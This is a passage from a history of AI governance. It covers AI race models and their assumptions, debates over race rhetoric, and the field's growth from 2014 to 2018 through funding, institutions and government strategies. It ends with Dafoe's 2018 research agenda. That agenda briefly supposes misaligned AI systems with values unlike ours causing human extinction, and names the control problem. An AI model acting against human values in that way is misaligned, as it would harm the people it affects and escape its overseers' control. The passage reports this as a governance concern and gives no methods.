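Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team then chooses the same safety level, s, and each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Giving up a small amount of safety raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's victory. But the team also loses that amount of safety in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams and both µ and e at 1, the safety level is 1/2, so the risk is 50%. If the teams knew each other's capabilities, the risk would be 67%.

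Between these cases is one in which each team knows only its own capability. The formulas give the following risks for two teams:

| Range of capabilities and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell how close the race is has less reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak.

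The report's abstract goes too far in claiming that danger grows the more teams know about one another. In the table's last row, learning about rivals lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception when enmity is low. They suggest that teams should share information in some circumstances and keep it secret in others, but add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

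### The assumptions behind the results

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Shulman and Armstrong had promised a model with random variation in development times in their 2011 abstract, but the 2013 report left out that variation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reintroduces it. When luck matters a great deal, giving up safety adds little to the chance of winning, and both sides are more careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge. It becomes more dangerous only when small leads are highly decisive. In one of the paper's examples, this happens once a net lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

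The teams in the 2013 model also make a single decision and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore reduces the danger in this model, nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. The two models would lead a regulator to different decisions about whether companies should disclose their capabilities. The 2026 model looks closer to the present, when companies repeatedly release new systems and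 watch what their rivals release.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Customers may pay for a reliable product, in which case competition encourages some kinds of safety. A hasty developer might also cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow everyone down. The model applies best to precautions that protect outsiders and bring the developer no advantage.

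*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows when safety research can make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states can wait, deploy a weaker technology they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they have. Suppose a state thinks a 20% risk of disaster is too high for the powerful version and uses a weaker one with a 5% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, which the state will accept. The state switches to the powerful version, so the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 15% even though the research made that version safer.

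Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements always help. That point comes sooner between bitter enemies, because they are readier to use the most dangerous version of the technology anyway, so making it safer is less likely to change their behaviour. The three also found that a close race is not always the worst kind. A state far behind may give up, but a capable state somewhat behind a hated rival has the most to gain from a dangerous technology, so it may gamble on one and become more careful once it catches up.

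### Whether anyone would keep to an agreement

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. A treaty between such players needs outside enforcement. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, sets out when that description is correct.

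Two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or hurry. The first to succeed gets a payoff A, and the second a smaller payoff B. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. A careful country facing one that hurries comes first with probability x, which is below one half. A country gains by hurrying while the other is careful only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

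If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, two careful countries can each expect 6, and a country that hurries alone can expect 8 − c. If c is 1, hurrying alone gives 7, so both countries hurry and can each expect only 5. If c is 3, hurrying alone gives 5, so neither country wants to break an agreement to be careful. But a country that expects the other to hurry still does better by hurrying too. With c at 3, the countries therefore need reassurance and a way to check on each other more than they need punishment.

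*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result with a different argument. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, a pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. This contradicts the claim that no agreement could hold unless catastrophe were more likely than not.

Both arguments work best if the two sides agree about the danger. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will go ahead, and the second then has reason to follow. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. They also count the full harm even when the careful country wins, so caution achieves nothing once the other side has hurried. If the danger depended on who finished first, a country would have some reason to stay careful even if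 its rival did not.

RAND paid for this work partly with gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy and other donors, so it is weak evidence that the race problem had spread beyond the specialists' circle. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, an established political science journal. Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, had helped to model technology races in the 1980s, and he and Koh had a grant from the National Science Foundation, though they thank Dafoe for conversations.

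### The danger of race talk

Some specialists worried almost immediately that describing a race might start one. In December 2013, two months after the model appeared, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) discussed a friend's warning that governments might begin racing earlier if they took the idea seriously. Tomasik thought the risk was modest, because the basic idea was too well known to contain and governments that thought about it decades ahead would have time to negotiate. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not prevent the creation of AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Chalmers published this in 2010, so people at West Point had accepted the logic of the race before anyone at Oxford modelled it.

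In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the language of a race as a risk, separate from the risk of an actual race. They warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would favour cooperation. Their criticism came from within the specialist community, since Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on existential risk at Cambridge and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussions about the 2013 model.

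The models give Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh some support, because teams can act only on what they believe about their rivals. A leader that wrongly thinks a rival is close behind will cut safety just as it would if the rival were really there. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar error in the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own force. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. One case cannot show that talk alone drives races, and the two countries had many other reasons for hostility.

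CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warned that the arms-race narrative misjudged the risks of AI and created new ones. Governments had not needed the specialists to introduce them to the idea of a race. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would rule the world, and China had set itself the goal of leading by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology firms also promoted a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it continues his earlier criticism more than it independently confirms it.

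Others could easily use the specialists' own premise to argue against them. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country months behind in AI might be behind for good, which would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable. Shulman and Armstrong had started from the same premise in 2011 but concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons.

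## When attention became substantial, 2014 to 2018

Very few people earned a living from AI policy in 2013, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their race model. By the end of 2018 Oxford had a centre for AI governance, diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and governments from Canada to China had published AI strategies. Newspaper coverage of AI had been climbing since about 2010. The specialists began hiring for policy posts at the end of 2015, and most governments acted from 2016 onwards. A few people had written about governing AI long before anyone acted on it, but academic papers on the subject became numerous only from about 2017, after officials had become involved.

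Existential-risk specialists caused part of this growth. Lawyers, arms-control campaigners and computer scientists who studied unfair software caused much of the rest, and some of them had started earlier.

### Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Most of it is about how machines might outthink people and why they would then be hard to control, but a late chapter, "The strategic picture", is about policy. In that chapter, Bostrom repeats his advice to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and uses the 2013 race model to argue that rival projects should collaborate. He also proposes a "common good principle", under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. A company could honour it by promising to share with everyone any profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. Bostrom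 hoped that developers would adopt the principle voluntarily and that laws and treaties would follow.

Much of this had appeared in his earlier papers. The book mattered because it reached far more people. Burden and colleagues mention its media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

It is hard to say how much *Superintelligence* contributed to this attention, because AI itself was improving quickly. From about 2012, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) brought large gains in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Brundage (2019) cites a study that found *New York Times* coverage of AI rose substantially from around 2010, four years before the book. His doctoral thesis, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was written partly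 while he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The people he and his supervisor interviewed agreed that technical progress helped explain the new interest in AI's effects on society. Without *Superintelligence*, the public would probably still have heard more about AI's dangers in 2015 than in 2010, though perhaps less than it did about machines escaping control.

### The Puerto Rico conference

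In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The conference led to an open letter, a list of research priorities and $10 million from Musk. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits the conference with launching all of the institute's work that year.

The letter called for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) puts the number of signatories at more than 8,000. They included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. But signatories did not have to agree that superintelligence was near or that governments should regulate AI, so a computer scientist who wanted more money for software testing could sign as readily as Bostrom.

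The letter still had a large effect on one donor, Musk, who said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had told the world that safety was important. He was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre on existential risk, so the letter did not introduce him to the subject. Open Philanthropy staff who attended the conference thought it had drawn prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety, many of whom then seemed to take the issue more seriously. The staff wrote this while explaining why the foundation was funding the institute, so they had reason to describe the conference favourably.

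### How much of the money went to policy

On the day of Musk's gift, CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would fund technical research and the rest would go to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The Future of Life Institute then invited proposals for projects by individuals or small teams and for new centres to work on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Musk's gift supplied $6 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

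On 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. The only grant for a centre, worth $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. That was 21% of the announced total, or 23% of the later one.

That figure is only a rough guide to the policy share. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as being for "policy and technical research", so some of the $1.5 million may have paid for computer science. But the list of winners in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also includes several smaller awards with a policy purpose. Peter Asaro was to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm, Heather Roff how to keep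 weapons under meaningful human control, and Michael Webb how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Wendell Wallach received $180,000 for workshops on controlling autonomous machines, and Moshe Vardi $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and work. The awards to Wallach, Vardi and Bostrom total about $1.75 million, a quarter of the amount the institute announced. The true policy share was probably somewhat higher, but technical work clearly received most of the money, as CSER had said it would.

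The competition also shows how small the field was. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, helped run it, and Bostrom won the largest grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that a staff member involved in its own decision was a friend and former colleague of Dewey. The foundation thought the review panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring people already in AI safety. That assessment would be more credible from someone with fewer ties to the applicants, though such a person might have been hard to find in 2015.

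Open Philanthropy was not trying to bring about new laws. One of its reservations about the grant was that more attention to AI might lead to "counterproductive regulation", but on balance it expected work of this kind to make bad rules less likely.

### The first paid strategists

Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. According to the proposal, quoted in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), the centre was meant to develop policies that governments and companies could enact to deal with AI's long-term effects. When Oxford announced the grant, Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute said that rising interest was allowing policy analysts to enter the field "for the first time". MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) reports that the centre was still looking for its first research fellows that December. Paid policy work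 there therefore began in earnest in 2016, about two years after *Superintelligence*.

A much larger grant came in December 2015 from outside the specialists' usual donors. The Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity, gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Bostrom's institute among the participants. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) says that the proposal came from CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre, but that the new centre would be independent. MIRI valued the grant at $15 million over ten years, ten times the award for Bostrom's strategy centre. The grant was to cover AI's medium-term and long-term effects, so the specialists had helped raise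 money for a subject wider than their own.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives the best estimate of what the specialists spent in these years. Organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, about $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. Although total spending doubled in 2016, strategy budgets grew by only about 20%. Early in 2017 the Oxford institute and its joint centre with Cambridge were still the only large group working on AI strategy. Dafoe's team at Yale, then called Global Politics of AI, was one of several much smaller groups that mostly paid low salaries or none.

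The estimate leaves out people working on near-term AI policy, and people working on auditing or transparency for other reasons, so it measures the specialists' growth but doesn't measure their share of AI governance. It also counts spending, which could grow without any more research getting done. When a researcher left a modestly paid non-profit job for a company such as OpenAI, recorded spending on that person could rise about tenfold.

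Headcounts for the period are unreliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 50 full-time technical researchers for 2015. A reader who had been around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI, and the analyst conceded that 50 was too high. The figure is too high because the method assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. GovAI, for example, is listed with 40 people and a founding date of 2018, so the same method would give it 40 people in 2018. GovAI's own report for that year gives six and a half, not counting affiliates.

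### From Asilomar to GovAI

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. Participants agreed on 23 principles, which several thousand AI researchers later signed. One principle matches the lesson of the 2013 race model: teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening". He thought coordination would be especially hard between national governments.

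In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, Dafoe used that remark to explain why AI raised political problems as well as technical ones. He described "the AI governance problem" as the task of devising global norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI. He also listed more immediate problems, including unfair algorithms in hiring, lending and policing. In January 2018 he gave a talk with the same title to security scholars at Stanford and told them that government and company leaders were already asking for advice.

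That year his group took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and published its research agenda. The GovAI report for 2018 lists five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and two new project managers, who together filled one and a half posts. The group produced more than ten papers and reports. Its work reached a very large audience for such a small team. More than 50 news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report largely prepared by GovAI on how criminals and governments might misuse AI.

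### Lawyers, arms controllers and fairness researchers

People with no special interest in extinction had been working on related questions for longer. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we should be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. The journal *AI & Society* began in 1987 and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1992. Brundage finds that neither had a lasting place in the later discussion, and suspects that readers saw little urgency. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". Etzioni later became a prominent critic of worries about superintelligence, so an early interest in safe machines did not always lead to Bostrom's conclusions.

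A British national funding council brought researchers together to write principles for robotics, which came out in 2011, six years before Asilomar. Law professors and roboticists have met at the American We Robot conference since 2012. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference. Two years later, in a nonbinding resolution, the full Parliament formally asked the European Commission to propose legislation on liability and to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The resolution dealt mainly with who pays when a robot injures someone.

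Arms controllers moved faster. Their efforts went back to at least 2004, and in early 2013 they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a worldwide ban on weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. By the end of that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, had agreed to discuss these weapons. They had already negotiated over landmines and blinding lasers. Belfield gives AI researchers much of the credit because arms-control organisations and diplomats relied on their expertise.

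The specialists joined an existing campaign against autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015) published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and by 2020 about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing such weapons with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon said it would not develop them. The campaign had not won a ban when Belfield wrote, but he thought its prospects were similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs at the same stage.

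A third group came from within machine learning. Researchers who studied fairness, accountability and transparency began meeting as FAT ML, a workshop that Belfield dates to December 2014. They worried that software trained on records of past human decisions could repeat human prejudice. The press also covered the issue, for instance when Google's image software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas.

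Some of this research led directly to possible rules. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a lending program should be equally likely to approve people who would repay, whatever their race. A lender seeking only profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to judge a small minority accurately, so it refuses loans to some reliable borrowers in that group. Hardt's rule shifts some of the cost of poor predictions to the lender, which then has a reason to improve them. A regulator could in principle check compliance without knowing how the program works, provided the lender kept records of who repaid. Dafoe cited Hardt in his slides, so the specialists knew of this research while they were defining their field.

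Fairness researchers soon had institutions as well. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League began in November 2016, and the AI Now Institute opened in New York in November 2017. AI Now grew out of a July 2016 symposium that the White House helped host, so its founders were talking to officials more than a year before the institute opened.

A smaller group, scholars of responsible innovation, came to AI after working on nanotechnology and synthetic biology. They ask whether researchers think ahead about a technology's effects, examine their own assumptions, include the public and change course in response. Brundage trained in this tradition at Arizona State University and then worked with Dafoe and Bostrom. Although his career connected the two fields, he found that scholars of responsible innovation and of AI governance had mostly worked without reference to each other.

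### Governments and companies begin to act

The Obama administration held a series of public workshops on AI in 2016 and published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that October. The report covered safety, fairness, weapons and regulation. It also discussed superintelligence, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Existential-risk researchers had got their subject into an official document, but it was not given the priority they wanted.

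Brundage attended two of the workshops and thought they were a poor way to consult the public. They were mostly lectures followed by questions, and the speakers offered a narrow range of views about the future. He compared them with a consultation on asteroids for NASA, in which ordinary people received careful introductory material, questioned experts in writing and discussed several policies that NASA was actually choosing between. The White House workshops raised the profile of AI policy, but any effect on decisions is harder to identify.

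National strategies followed quickly. Canada announced one in March 2017 and China published its plan that July. By early 2020 Belfield counted more than 30 national and international strategies to which AI researchers had contributed. The number is a poor measure of how much governing took place, because many of these strategies were mainly plans to fund research and help domestic companies, and they count the same as strategies that promised oversight. It also leaves out governments that acted without a strategy. In the United States, California and other states were already making rules for driverless cars, and New York had begun to address algorithmic accountability.

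New public bodies are firmer evidence that attention had become substantial. In November 2017 the British government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which Belfield says AI researchers had proposed and lobbied for. The European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to write ethics guidelines, and one of its commissioners indicated that future EU law would build on their work.

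Google is the clearest case of a company turning outside concern into an internal rule. In March 2018 its staff and the public learned that it was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles for its own use of AI. The employees objected to military work and were not asking Google to guard against superintelligence. They had leverage because their skills were in short supply.

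### Counting publications and guidelines

Two literature reviews date the growth of academic work on AI governance to about 2017 or 2018. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) finds significant numbers of papers from 2017 and a surge in the 2020s, while *Responsible AI Governance* (2024) reports that the subject has received much attention since 2018. Both reviews began by searching for papers that mention AI together with "governance", and the 2025 review also accepted "regulation".

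A search of that kind misses a lot of earlier work. A law professor writing about robots and liability, or Yudkowsky writing about friendly AI, might use neither word. The 2025 review narrowed about 6,000 papers down to 510 that bore on kinds of AI system covered by the EU's AI Act, so its trend partly reflects what European legislators later chose to regulate. The 2024 review is much smaller, covering 61 studies, only 19 of them empirical. Neither review counts uses of the phrase "AI governance" by year, so neither shows when the name caught on.

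Another measure suggests that the name "AI governance" spread slowly. Researchers can label their Google Scholar profiles with the subjects they study. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that 45 had chosen "AI governance" in 2022, four years after GovAI opened, and more than 300 by 2025. Many people who worked on the subject never used the label, and some probably added it only after it became fashionable.

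Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena made the best-known count of ethics guidelines, finding 84 documents in 2019. Companies, governments and professional bodies had published 88% of them after 2016. This fits a surge that began around the time of Asilomar, and Belfield says that over a dozen sets of principles followed the Asilomar list. But the list did not necessarily inspire them, and many of the later documents concentrated on privacy and fairness. The count also gives a page on a company's website the same weight as guidelines that a government meant to turn into law. It records what organisations said they valued, so it can't be used to tell whether their engineers did anything differently.

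### Who was first

Others had written about governing advanced AI before the existential-risk researchers did. Wiener had raised the problem of control by 1960, and Joy's essay of April 2000 proposed inspections and limits on research two years before Bostrom's paper on existential risks. But unlike Joy, Posner and McGinnis, who published proposals while having other professions, Bostrom, Shulman and their colleagues kept working on the subject. They developed the race argument into a formal model, and by 2015 they had money to hire people. They also seem to have created the first paid research posts on policy for smarter-than-human AI, though the evidence for this is largely their own account.

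It is less clear who first called AI governance a field. Dafoe was using the term by late 2017, but in January of that year a group of American donors had launched a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, based at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab. In late 2017 Urs Gasser, a Harvard legal scholar, and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida published *A Layered Model for AI Governance*. By November 2018 the term was being used in a special issue of a Royal Society journal for work on accountability, fairness and transparency. The issue's introduction, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018), presents eight authors' analyses of ethical, legal and technical problems.

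Dafoe therefore did not invent the phrase, and nobody needed to learn it from him. The groups were also in contact early on, since a GovAI researcher worked with Baobao Zhang on a $250,000 grant from the Harvard and MIT fund. Dafoe defined the field around advanced AI, founded a centre on that definition and wrote a long list of questions for others to take up. GovAI called his agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field, which is more plausible than the claim that he named it.

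Existential-risk researchers were not the first to influence AI policy. In late 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared and before the Future of Life Institute existed, states had already agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The European Parliament took up AI through its concern with robots and liability, and White House officials were hearing from fairness researchers by the summer of 2016.

Belfield makes the best case for a later but broader influence. He argues that researchers' activism in 2015 helped set the terms of debate about safe and beneficial AI, and that governments then adopted those terms in their principles and strategies. He worked at CSER, though, and his "AI community" includes weapons campaigners and Google employees as well as existential-risk specialists, so it is unclear from his argument how much credit the specialists deserve. By 2018 the specialists did have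 access to policymakers. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee, and Bostrom attended a technology summit that President Macron convened in Paris. No one has traced a law, budget or public body to either appearance.

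## The 2018 research agenda and how it set the field's questions

Dafoe drafted his research agenda in July 2017 and published it on 27 August 2018. He had already told an effective altruism conference in Boston that the world urgently needed research on "AI grand strategy" (Dafoe 2017), and the agenda's 50 or so pages list what that research might cover.

His intended readers, including effective altruists, already prioritized extreme stakes, but he did not claim that extreme dangers were likely or necessarily the most important. He focused on risks partly because people often need to foresee them earlier than opportunities, and partly because markets are less likely to deal with them.

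Dafoe asks readers to suppose that, a year from now, a leading laboratory decides that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as lie detection, persuasion, hacking, military strategy or AI research itself. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to make them safe, or how to release them without doing harm. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Much of the rest of the agenda follows from this scenario, in which a few companies and governments are central and researchers can use the years before the breakthrough to work out what advice those companies and governments will need.

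His complaint that scholars had paid negligible attention to AI is hard to reconcile with his own footnotes, which cite economists on automation, strategists on nuclear first strikes and computer scientists on fairness. He also urged researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". The complaint is more convincing if it means that few of these experts had applied their knowledge to machines far more capable than those of 2018.

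### Four routes to catastrophe

Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe, including misaligned machines and "robust totalitarianism". Dictators have usually needed the consent of officers who might refuse an order, but autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without those officers. Cheap sensors, lie detectors and maps of people's social connections could expose opponents before they could organise.

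War between great powers, possibly nuclear, could start in several ways. A country that expected AI to give its rival a decisive first strike might attack before the rival was ready. Automated forces might also escalate a crisis faster than people could manage it. Dafoe also thought misaligned AI systems, with values different from ours, could cause human extinction if they were better than people at most tasks. He considered this much more likely in a race.

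Even if people avoided all of this, Dafoe thought competition might slowly wear away what they cared about. For example, a country that protects its citizens' privacy might compete with a rival that trains better systems on data taken from everybody. The country can give up some privacy or fall behind, and a year later it faces the same choice about something else. Dafoe calls this value erosion, and it can happen without anyone wanting it.

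Dafoe widened the specialists' subject well beyond the control problem that MIRI worked on. Tyranny, war and value erosion do not require a machine that is better than people at everything, so a reader who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion could still find work to do.

He describes all these dangers as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thinks building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these dangers. For misaligned AI, that holds only if the institutions can stop everyone from building such a system until somebody finds a safe design, which could take a very long time.

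### Technical forecasts, politics and ideal institutions

Dafoe compares the field to planning a new city. Some people need to know the price and strength of steel, others need to understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how those aims might conflict, and others need to draw a plan that all these groups could accept. He calls the corresponding clusters of research the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and gives them about 19, 14 and 4 pages respectively.

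Dafoe begins the technical part by asking how suddenly AI might improve, because there is little point in studying the order in which abilities will arrive if most of them arrive together. Progress could jump if it depends on several inputs at once. Let X, Y and Z stand for computing power, data and algorithms, and suppose that progress equals the smallest of them, min(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 lifts it to 1 in one step. Similarly, if a lot of computing power were sitting unused, a single discovery about algorithms might cause a jump. Dafoe cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI for the view that progress could be rapid and general, and Hanson, Katja Grace and others against it, and does not choose between them.

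The technical question that matters most for governance is how much safety costs. Dafoe distinguishes three cases. In the easy case, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1% to 10% of a system's development cost. In the medium case this takes 10% to 100%, and in the hard case it takes more. If a system costs $1 billion to develop, a company in the easy case spends at most $100 million on making it safe, and lawsuits and ordinary regulation may be enough to ensure that it does. In the hard case the company spends more than another $1 billion, and a rival that skips the safety work can build two systems for the same money.

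People who expect the medium case still disagree about whether developers will do the work that safety requires. Some think companies already have good reason to, as bridge builders do. Others expect a few accidents to lead to consumer pressure and laws that give companies a reason. Dafoe points out that this second view depends on recoverable accidents happening before an irrecoverable one.

The part on politics covers topics from elections to arms control. Dafoe asks whether AI will make dictatorships more durable, how governments will respond if many people lose their jobs, and whether countries will prop up national AI companies as they once did steelmakers and airlines. He also asks when a government might take control of AI research for national security reasons. He treats the race between developers as still needing study, and asks whether a smaller lead always makes a race more dangerous.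 He cites a counterexample, a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the rivals are far apart.

Dafoe thought countries would find it easier to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

- All of them see large gains from an agreement.
- They trust one another.
- They agree on what counts as compliance.
- Outsiders can check compliance quickly.
- A country that keeps its word loses little if another cheats.
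- Nobody has much to gain by cheating.

He thought AI did badly on the last four. Its advantages were that fear of extinction might make an agreement very valuable, and that China and the West were then on better terms than the rivals in earlier arms races.

Dafoe also compared four kinds of international body. A safety agency would only set standards. A stronger body would inspect countries and authorise others to impose sanctions on violators, and a still stronger one would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would own the dangerous technology, as the United States proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. He thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He left open why great powers would hand over enough authority to create the strongest body.

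Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda and of the field. He asks what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough, what values they share, and how to protect a global institution from dictators and oppressive majorities. Some agreements might be easier to reach early, such as a promise to share future wealth, because nobody yet knows who will own it.

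He also saw a conflict between security and autonomy. Preventing catastrophe might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of projects and the power to shut them down. These are among the tools he feared would make tyranny permanent. He asked what arrangement would prevent catastrophe with the least intrusion, but did not answer.

### How he chose the questions

Effective altruists often compare causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and Dafoe told researchers to compare questions in the same way. He thought a question was more likely to be important if it bore directly on an urgent policy decision, and more likely to be tractable if somebody could state a well-defined way to answer it. It was more likely to be neglected if the answer would not add to anyone's profit or power and no established discipline was working on it. He said researchers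 should also consider their own expertise and interests.

In practice this test excluded very little. Dafoe declined to rank his questions, and suggested that perhaps the simplest rule was for people to start with the ones that most interested them. He had already made the main selection by limiting the document to extreme risks.

The test also steers people away from subjects that already have a research community. Researchers had been holding workshops on unfair software since 2014, so discrimination would count as less neglected however much harm it did. Discrimination appears in the agenda partly as a lesson for safety research. When Google's image software labelled black people as gorillas, the company removed the label, and Dafoe uses this as an example of a local patch that will not work for more advanced systems.

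Dafoe gives unemployment and inequality about two pages, and covers public opinion and regulation in one paragraph. Synthetic biology appears only in a list of other technologies. He does not discuss copyright, who should pay when an AI system injures someone, or whether a machine could itself be harmed. He thought questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AI with human-like general abilities arrived within ten years. The brief treatment of regulation is the most surprising gap, because much of the field would soon be working on ordinary national laws.

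Dafoe justified the urgency with a survey of machine-learning researchers that he had co-written with four others. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. Most also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Dafoe warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable, since the respondents had no record of accurate prediction and were experts in building AI rather than in forecasting. But his case depends only on the chance not being negligible, which would still have been true if the median were off by ten or twenty years.

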